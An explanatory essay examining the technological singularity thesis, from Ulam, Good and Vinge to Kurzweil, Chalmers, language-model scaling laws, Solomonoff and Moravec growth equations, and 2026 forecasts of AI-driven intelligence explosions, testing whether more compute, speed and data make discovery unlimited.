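# The technological singularity and the claim that computing power, speed and data make discovery unlimited

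## What the singularity thesis claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that people can no longer predict or follow it. The argument for it is that machines may one day do research better than people, including research on designing machines. They would then design still better machines, and the rate of discovery would exceed all earlier limits. Much of this argument's appeal depends on a further belief that discovery is limited mainly by resources, so that enough computing power, speed and data would remove the limits. A person can accept either the argument or this further belief without accepting the other.

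### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with the mathematician about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In that sentence, Ulam does not mention intelligent machines or make clear which of the two men chose the word, though later writers credited it to von Neumann.

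Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced the expectation that thinking machines would soon outstrip people to Alan Turing in 1951, and found a first account of how this would happen in a 1959 text by the statistician I. J. Good. The version people still quote comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reprinted the core of this argument. Good also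 expected that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first one within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's mechanism with Ulam's word "singularity". He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and thought that without it people would have an abundance of new technology but never properly absorb it. He compared the change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and people. Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence (computers, networks, close links between people and computers, and biology),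 three of which depend largely on better hardware. He based his date largely on the hardware trend, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If he was wrong, he said, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work behind it.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, used the history of technology to argue for the singularity. He argued that technology advances through positive feedback, because the methods produced at one stage help create the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, which accelerates progress further. When one method reaches its limits, as he expected the shrinking of transistors to do by 2019, another replaces it. He plotted 49 calculators and computers and found that speed per dollar doubled every three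 years between 1910 and 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technological progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Counting each decade in full at the rate reached by its end gives 20,460 years, with ten years at double speed, ten at fourfold speed and so on up to 1,024-fold. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800. The unit of progress is more doubtful than the arithmetic. Computing speed per dollar can be looked up, but Kurzweil took the overall rate from the shrinking gaps between "paradigm shifts", which depend on someone's judgment of what counts as one.

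These authors meant different things by the singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted them into three schools and noted that their strong versions contradict one another. Extending a hardware curve to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts both Vinge's view that such machines make the future unpredictable and Good's view that they would make progress depart from the old curve. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher Chalmers identified a loose use of the word, for rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, for speed and intelligence that go to infinity. He took Good's intelligence explosion, with or without the infinity, as the core sense.

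### Four claims

The singularity thesis combines four claims that people often treat as one: that machines can do research, that more resources produce more discovery, that these discoveries speed up further research, and that discovery has no limit. Each of the first three can be true while the next is false.

The claim that more resources produce more discovery needs its own evidence, separate from evidence that machines can do research. If a laboratory had a program as good as its best chemist, a thousand copies would not necessarily discover a thousand times as much. Most of the copies would add nothing if they all shared one instrument or generated the same ideas in the same order.

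Even if extra resources lead to more discoveries, the process speeds itself up only if those discoveries improve the researcher. A company that doubled its chips might double its output of theorems about prime numbers without any of those theorems improving its next chip or program. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops through which the process could speed itself up: better AI software, better chip technology, and more chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because each cycle requires only training a new model, while each cycle of the production loop requires new factories.

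AI can help improve AI without causing runaway progress, so three terms need to be distinguished. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, at any speed and with any share of human work. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. An intelligence explosion means that AI improves AI so fast that years of AI progress take months or less. In his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. A programmer who saves an hour a day by using an AI assistant to build its successor is already taking part in recursive self-improvement, but the process may be far from meeting that condition.

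Finally, an intelligence explosion can have limits. Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics forbid endless growth in speed and intelligence, and concluded only that both might go far beyond the human level in a short time. Yudkowsky's explosion also ends at physical limits. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite, however large, but he came closest to denying any limit because he held that a new method always replaces an exhausted one. The claim that discovery is unlimited is therefore not part of the thesis as its best-known defenders put it, and refuting that claim does not refute the thesis.

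The same division helps in interpreting the declarations of 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity" in May, and in July Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both announced that the singularity was here. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, observed that they used the same words for different positions, and noted that Altman's essay of June 2025 had described only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", distinct from an AI system that updates its own code autonomously. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, that none of these executives had defined the term. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was more specific in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He opened his October lecture to the International Monetary Fund with the view that the early stages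 of the singularity have begun, and pointed to AI that now works at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. That is a reason to believe that machines can do research, but it does not on its own settle whether recursive self-improvement becomes a runaway process.

### What counts as a discovery

"Discovery" covers at least four activities, and a claim about resources may hold for one and fail for another.

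Some discoveries come from searching a defined set of possibilities. A mathematician trying to prove a conjecture knows in advance what counts as a proof, and a computer can check any candidate written out in full. The search for a molecule that blocks a particular enzyme is similar, except that the check takes place in a test tube.

Other discoveries are regularities in data. Johannes Kepler worked from tables of planetary positions and found that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. He could state the pattern without knowing why it held.

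Isaac Newton supplied the reason with a new theory, universal gravitation. It proposed a force acting between all bodies, an idea that was neither an entry in Kepler's tables nor a curve fitted to them. This one force explained the orbits of planets, the tides and the fall of a stone.

Making a technology work is a separate task from discovering the principle behind it. Fritz Haber showed in 1909 that nitrogen and hydrogen would combine into ammonia under high pressure. Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF took until 1913 to open an industrial-scale plant, and they had to learn more about steel, valves and catalysts than about the principle of the reaction.

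### Faster, more and unlimited

Suppose a laboratory would make ten discoveries in the next ten years. If machines let it make the same ten in one year, discovery has become faster. If they let it make a hundred in the ten years, there is more discovery, perhaps including some that the old staff would never have reached. Discovery is unlimited only if no number, however large, caps the total. A laboratory could meet that condition by making one discovery a year forever, without speeding up, but not by making ten in one year and then no more.

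Vinge acknowledged that the benefits of speed might be limited. He called a human-like mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. "Strong" superhumanity would need a better mind as well as a faster one. Chalmers likewise distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines only think faster, and held that either could occur without the other.

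How fast is "faster"? The answer depends on the pattern of growth. The table follows four quantities that all start at 1.

| Pattern | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: add 1 each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Exponential: double each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Faster than exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, then 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 |
| Singular: each doubling takes half as long as the last | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | no finite value |

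The bottom row shows singular growth, which in a mathematical model would reach infinity at a finite date. It matches a speed explosion that Chalmers quoted from an early essay by Yudkowsky. The argument is a version of one that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. In this scenario, machines of human ability need two years to double computing speed. They then think twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The generation time, or the time one trip around the loop takes, keeps halving, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In the table, singular growth trails plain doubling for three and a half years and overtakes it only in the last six months.

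A quantity can grow faster than exponentially and still be finite at every date. Kurzweil's law describes growth of this kind.

### The inputs to research

Arguments about resources need a few terms from computing and economics. The numbers that follow are invented.

Compute, short for computing power, has three uses in AI research. Training compute builds a model, experimental compute tests ideas for better models, and inference compute runs a finished one. A company with 1,000 chips might spend 500 on training and 300 on experiments, and use the remaining 200 to run 2,000 copies of its model as researchers. If it moves 100 chips from experiments to inference, it gains 1,000 artificial researchers but loses a third of its capacity to test their ideas. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a given level of AI capability requires. If a new method trains an equally good model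 on 250 chips instead of 500, algorithmic efficiency in training has doubled.

Research labour is the thinking work of research, whether people or AI systems do it. A hundred scientists, together with AI systems that do the work of another 900, supply the labour of 1,000.

Diminishing returns set in when each further unit of an input adds less than the one before. Ten researchers may produce ten results a year, ten more may add five, and the next ten only two. Total output still rises, from ten to fifteen to seventeen, so diminishing returns slow growth but do not by themselves limit how high output can go.

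Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. If 1 per cent more researchers produce 0.5 per cent more results, the elasticity is 0.5. At that value, twice as many researchers produce only 41 per cent more results, and ten times the results takes a hundred times as many researchers. A related measure, the return to research, tracks a technology over time. It is the number of times the technology's level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If a device becomes four times as good while the total effort ever spent on it doubles, the return is 2.

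Elasticity of substitution describes how easily one input replaces another. A hypothetical laboratory with 100 researchers and 100 instruments produces 100 results a year. It then replaces the 100 researchers with 100,000 artificial ones but adds no instruments. If the elasticity is near zero, each result needs one researcher and one instrument, so output stays at 100. At an elasticity of 1, with both inputs weighted equally, output rises to about 3,160. If researchers can fully replace instruments, it rises to about 50,000.

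## The case that more compute, speed and data bring more discovery

### Compute

The best-known argument for compute comes from the history of AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over seventy years, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human insight by a large margin. Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and he thought his field kept making the mistake of relying on human insight.

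He attributed the pattern to most researchers working as if the available computation were fixed. If it were, the quickest way to improve a program would be to write human knowledge into it. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, falling costs make far more computation available. A program that searches or learns can use the extra computation, while one built on hand-written knowledge mostly cannot.

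Most chess researchers wanted programs that used human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and lost to others who used statistics and much more computation. In computer vision, neural networks likewise replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

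Sutton wrote that search and learning are the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computation. He wanted AI agents that can discover as people do, instead of agents that contain what people have already discovered. That ambition extends his lesson from AI to science, but his cases only partly support it. In all of them, a computer could easily score each attempt by checking whether a game was won or a transcript matched the spoken words. A chemist who wants to score a thousand proposed catalysts has to make and test them.

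### What ten times the compute buys

Sutton gave no numbers, but scaling laws provide them for language models. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and researchers measure its error as "test loss". The lower the loss, the more probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that test loss falls as a power of model size, data and compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the exponents are small. For compute the exponent is 0.050, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11 per cent, and halving it would take about a million times the compute. The law became influential because it held over many orders of magnitude, which let companies forecast the performance of a large model from smaller ones.

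Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more data. Their answer, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the test loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of text. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too small a model and too little data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, more parameters mean fewer tokens. The best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and most large models at the time of Chinchilla had far fewer. Chinchilla, with 70 billion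 parameters, outperformed DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which used the same compute but a quarter of the data.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the formula and got significantly different values for E and β than the original estimates. The table uses the refitted values (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366), starting with a model of Chinchilla's size and then raising compute tenfold twice, with each increase split equally between parameters and tokens.

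| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Test loss | Gap above the floor | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 | 13.9% |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 | 14.6% |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 | 15.2% |

Ten times the compute lowers a model's loss by less than 3 per cent, but that reduction closes a third of the gap between the loss and its floor. The next tenfold increase closes a third of what remains. More compute therefore always helps, but each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

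Later work has qualified both laws. They disagreed about how to spend extra compute, with the 2020 law putting most of it into a larger model. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced the conflict to the way the earlier study counted parameters and to the small models it used. Developers also deliberately depart from the 20-to-1 ratio, training small models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends because small models cost less to run afterwards. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that both laws find the best model for someone who will train it once and query it once. When users draw many answers per question, the best choice shifts towards smaller models trained for longer. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) adds that the mixture of the training data matters as well as its quantity. The Chinchilla formula is still widely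 used, although *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) reports that more than one set of values can fit the same training runs about equally well.

More compute now also improves models after this first stage of training. OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) that its o1 model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time on each problem. The graphs plotted compute on a logarithmic scale here too, so equal gains in accuracy required multiplying the compute.

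All these curves measure errors in predicting text or scores on tests with known answers. Some researchers claim to have measured a scaling law for discovery itself, but the language-model laws do not establish that claim. Those laws do show that one kind of learning has improved predictably as resources increased over a very wide range, and no one could say the same about the effect of money on most kinds of research.

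### Speed and number

Once a model can do research, more compute also means more researchers. Every new chemist needs more than twenty years of education, but a trained model can be copied, and each extra copy needs only the compute to run it. The model may also think faster than a person. A thousand copies can try a thousand ideas at once, but in a long proof, where each step depends on the previous one, a single researcher who thinks a thousand times faster would get further. Dario Amodei of Anthropic combined copies and speed in his phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024).

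In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued that once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers, the world should expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade. They argued that this would happen even without a software feedback loop in which AI improves itself, and even if compute stopped growing and algorithmic efficiency improved more slowly than it does now.

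*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September 2026, presents a stronger version of the argument that includes the feedback loop. Its 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

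The paper describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and this workforce then builds better AI systems. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because the software loop has the shortest delays.

Chan and colleagues estimate that the compute of a single leading developer could support the equivalent of "at least millions" of top human researchers. Such companies employ thousands today. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million.

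The estimate assumes that an AI system with expert ability will cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also counts all the tokens OpenAI could generate, so the company would have to stop serving customers to run the full workforce. But even a tenth of the lowest figure would be 200,000 researchers, and the conclusion that AI researchers could vastly outnumber human ones does not depend on the exact number.

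Whether they would produce correspondingly more is harder to say. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if the field had a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast. That is plausible, but adding researchers or speeding them up may not help as much as the reverse would hurt. For example, if a laboratory has one instrument per researcher and each result needs both, losing researchers reduces its output, but adding researchers without more instruments doesn't increase it.

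The paper bases its feedback loop on the return to research, which it takes from Ho and Whitfill (2025). If the return is above 1, the growing AI workforce outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress accelerates. The central estimates for three subfields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9. In the paper's model of fully automated AI research, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

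The evidence behind this projection is thin, as Chan and colleagues admit. The 90 per cent intervals around the three estimates run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. In two of the three subfields, the data are compatible with a return below 1, at which progress would fade instead of accelerating. The estimates also come from years in which compute grew very fast, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips. They may also err in the other direction, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

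Several bottlenecks could stop the process even with a favourable return:

- **Experiments.** The limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. Nobody yet knows whether they do.
- **Training data.** The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Mathematics and coding can use synthetic data and automatic checks instead, but biology may have to wait for slower and costlier feedback from the real world.
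- **Tasks that resist automation.** There are no good data on which tasks these will be or how much they will hold back the rest.
- **Waiting time.** A training run can take three months or more, whatever the number of researchers.

Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. This is not a consensus view. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees agreed that recursive self-improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen. The academics among them were more sceptical of explosive growth.

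### Data

In *The End of Theory* (2008), Chris Anderson, then editor of the magazine *Wired*, argued that very large datasets make correlation sufficient and allow scientists to stop looking for models. Traditionally, a scientist proposes an explanation and then tests it. Anderson thought that with petabytes of measurements (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), researchers could skip the explanation and use statistical algorithms on a large computing cluster to find patterns that no one had thought to look for.

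He took his examples from Google and genetics. Google ranked web pages by the links between them, without explaining why one page was better than another, and translated between languages without a theory of how they worked. The biologist Craig Venter sequenced all the DNA he could find in samples of seawater and air. He discovered thousands of unknown species but could say almost nothing about how they looked or lived, because he knew each only as a sequence unlike any in the databases.

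Anderson quoted Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, as saying that people can increasingly succeed without models. Norvig later denied having said it and called the statement silly. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), which he wrote with Alon Halevy and Fernando Pereira, argues that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less data in tasks such as translation. That claim is easier to support, but it does not show that science can do without theories, because the simple models are still models.

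In his Nobel lecture of December 2024, Demis Hassabis suggested why learning from data should work so widely. He conjectured that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model any pattern that nature generates. A classical algorithm is one that runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one. "Efficiently" means without having to try every possibility, and the number of possibilities usually grows very quickly with the size of the problem.

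His main example is proteins, which are chains of smaller molecules that fold into particular shapes. A typical chain could in principle take about 10^300 different shapes, too many for any computer to check. AlphaFold, the system for which Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, learned to predict the right shape from known cases. Hassabis thinks this is possible because natural things have a history of selection. Evolution kept the proteins that folded reliably, just as erosion shaped the mountains and gravity left only planets with stable orbits. What survives such a process has structure that a learning algorithm can use to narrow the search. He accepts that some problems may lack this structure. The factors of a very large number, for instance, are not the product of selection, so there may be no pattern to learn.

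If the conjecture is true, any system with enough examples and compute could make discoveries in a large part of science. No one has proved it or said precisely which patterns count as natural. Researchers would also still need to collect the examples. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures, which experimenters had worked out over roughly five decades.

### Ideas as combinations

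A fourth argument, from economics, is that using ideas adds to their supply. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman described new ideas as coming from combinations of old ones, much as better plant varieties come from crossing existing ones. Each successful new idea can then be combined with others to produce more. People who worry that science will run out of things to discover usually think of ideas instead as a stock that researchers use up.

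The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. A set of n ideas has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs and 200 make 19,900. Most pairs are worthless, and researchers have to spend time and money to find the ones that aren't.

In an invented example, researchers start with 100 ideas and can test 1,000 pairs of ideas a year, one in a hundred of which yields a new idea. The ten ideas they gain in the first year can pair with one another and with the original hundred, creating 1,045 new pairs, more than the researchers tested that year. After ten years they have 200 ideas and have tested 10,000 pairs, but the backlog of untested pairs has doubled from 4,950 to 9,900. They still gain only ten ideas a year. With ten times the testing capacity, they would have gained a hundred in the first year.

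In Weitzman's more general model, potential ideas also eventually become so abundant that growth is limited by the capacity to process them into usable form. That capacity depends on how much of its income a society invests, so growth settles at a steady rate instead of exploding. This matters for the singularity thesis because AI could raise the capacity directly, by sorting through combinations of ideas far faster than people can.

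The case depends largely on two assumptions in the basic model. The first is that later combinations have the same chance of success as earlier ones for the same spending, which rules out the possibility that the best pairings come first. The second is that processing is a single activity. A computer can discard many bad combinations cheaply, but turning a promising one into a working drug or engine takes laboratory and factory work, which faster sorting would not speed up.

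### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers set out the path from machine intelligence to superintelligence as a formal argument in *The Singularity*. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.
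2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, unless something prevents it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, unless something prevents it.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, unless something prevents it.

Chalmers was cautious about dates, allowing that "before long" could mean centuries and "soon after" could mean decades. The exceptions, which he called defeaters, include disasters, a deliberate decision to stop, and a lack of interest in continuing.

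He supported the second premise by pointing to how people are likely to build AI. Developers who reach human-level intelligence through programming or machine learning can probably go further by improving the same programs or running them on better hardware. Parents also produce human-level intelligence, but there is no obvious way to extend their method to produce much greater intelligence.

The third premise contains Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better successor. Chalmers's argument that this sequence reaches AI++ depends on his "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

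Without that thesis, the sequence may never get far. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer, assuming that intelligence can be measured on such a scale. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the machines keep improving forever without ever becoming more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first designer.

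Chalmers gave only brief evidence for proportionality: relatively small differences in design ability among people, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to produce very large differences in what they design. This is suggestive, but Turing worked when the theory of computing was new and a single person could still lay its foundations, so we can infer little from his example about how much the same talent would achieve in a mature field. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued against the thesis on the ground that good ideas become harder to find.

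### The premise they share

All these arguments assume that discovery is a form of search or learning that keeps yielding more as resources grow. Sutton explicitly names search and learning, and Weitzman describes researchers searching through combinations. Anderson and Hassabis rely on learning from data. Chan and colleagues increase the number of searchers, and Chalmers assumes that better searchers find proportionately better designs.

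The premise has two weak points. First, some discoveries may not be search or learning in the required sense. The economist Brad DeLong raised this when he reposted Sutton's essay in September 2025 and asked for which problems compute and general methods keep winning. Second, the yield can rise without end while each further step takes ten times the resources, as in the Chinchilla table. More discovery requires only that extra resources keep adding something, whereas an intelligence explosion requires each round of improvement to make the next one faster. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed that each side write down its curve of returns on cognitive investment, so that the historical record could prove some of the curves wrong.

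## The mathematics of runaway growth

### Solomonoff's model

In a speed explosion, machines repeatedly double their own speed. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Toby Ord uses this short version of Ray Solomonoff's argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Solomonoff's original model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also includes money and human researchers.

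Solomonoff began with the observation that the computing power a dollar buys had been doubling about every four years, thanks to at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers. Once machines could match these people, money could buy additional researchers. Let c be the size of the research community, people and machines together, and x the computing power per dollar. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then:

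dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = a × c

Here dc/dt is the rate at which *c* changes, and ln is the natural logarithm. In the first equation, the community grows faster when the same money buys more machines. In the second, the percentage improvement in computing is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set *a* at 0.173, which gives a doubling every four years if the community stays the same size, or every two years if the community is twice as large.

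An R of 1 means that one year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff calculated that c would then reach infinity after 4.62 years, or after 11.11 years with a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years with a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, and in his model c reaches infinity in a finite time with any positive budget.

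His main example used the middle figure. He expected that by about 2025, 10,000 machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost $100 million, and he assumed spending of $10 million a year from then on. He didn't take the infinity literally, because he wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have stopped being valid. The critical assumption in his equations was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Until then, that had required radically new technologies, such as transistors and then integrated circuits. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

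The roboticist Hans Moravec built a similar model around knowledge instead of money. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computing speed. For example, an algorithm that halves the work and a circuit that doubles the speed would together make a computer four times as effective. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computing speed grows exponentially. If computers instead add it at a rate proportional to their speed, both knowledge and speed reach infinity within a finite time.

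Moravec considered this too optimistic, because much new knowledge replaces older knowledge instead of adding to it. He tried weaker assumptions. If computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential, but if it grows as the square of knowledge, growth again reaches infinity. *Re: Hans Moravec* (Hanson, 1999) quotes the programmer Hal Finney, who doubted that knowledge could keep growing even in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, along with losses from coordinating ever more computers and people.

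### The growth equation

Moravec and Finney were disagreeing about how strongly progress feeds back on itself. A single equation can express the possibilities:

dA/dt = k × A^p

A is the level of a technology, k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p measures the feedback. When A doubles, the technology gains 2^p times as much per year as before. At p = 1 the yearly gain doubles along with A, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. The table starts with A at 1 and k at 1 per year.

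| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, the three columns would be hard to tell apart with imprecise measurements, since the first doubling takes 7.8 to 8.9 months in all of them. But at p = 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before. At p = 1, every doubling takes the same time, and at p = 1.2, each takes 13 per cent less time than the last. Because the doubling times at p = 1.2 shrink by a fixed percentage, infinitely many of them add up to only five years.

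Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that with the same starting values, an exponent p of 1 + 1/n leads to infinity after n years. An exponent of 1.2 gives five years and one of 1.01 gives a hundred. Moving p closer to 1 postpones the infinity, which disappears only when p reaches 1. The series of two years, one year, six months and so on corresponds to p = 2, where each doubling takes half as long as the last.

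In the projection by Chan and colleagues, each doubling of software quality also takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. If the doublings continued without limit, infinitely many would be complete in less than 19 months, within two months after the ninth doubling.

### Where the exponent comes from

Nothing so far shows what p should be. Recent models of AI research take it from the economist Charles Jones. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that a larger research effort would make an economy grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this. He proposed a model in which long-run growth depends on outside factors such as population growth. In the notation that Ord uses, its central equation is:

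dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is now the level of technology or knowledge, L the number of researchers, and δ (delta) the productivity of each one.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes what economists call stepping on toes. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's results and spend time coordinating, so twice as many usually produce less than twice as much. Doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 74 per cent if λ is 0.8, and doubles the speed if λ is 1. Solomonoff suspected that machines would do better than this, because people exchange ideas slowly, through speech, while the parts of one large machine could share all their information. He expected a machine n times as large to be much more than n times as productive. That would mean a λ above 1, which Jones's model rules out.

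The exponent β (beta) describes fishing out, in which researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more work. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of technology falls by 29 per cent each time the technology doubles.

With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. Since β is above zero, this exponent is below one, and growth is slower than exponential. Jones's model gets steady exponential growth only because the number of researchers also grows. If researchers double every 20 years, technology eventually doubles λ/β times every 20 years, or 1.6 times if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. Cumulative research effort also doubles every 20 years, so λ/β is the return to research, meaning the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

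Replacing people with AI systems changes the result because the number of researchers then depends on the technology they are improving. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour it supplies per unit of compute, and C for the compute available to run it. The labour of AI researchers is then:

L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

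If compute stays constant, this is the growth equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the artificial workforce, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ. But it also uses up easy ideas, which divides that rate by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning the return to research is above 1.

The table gives four invented cases.

| λ | β | Return to research | p | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
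|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.15 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.7 | 123% |

The top two rows have the same return, but their doublings shorten at different rates. In this model, the return therefore shows whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. A forecast also requires either λ or β, and the length of the first doubling.

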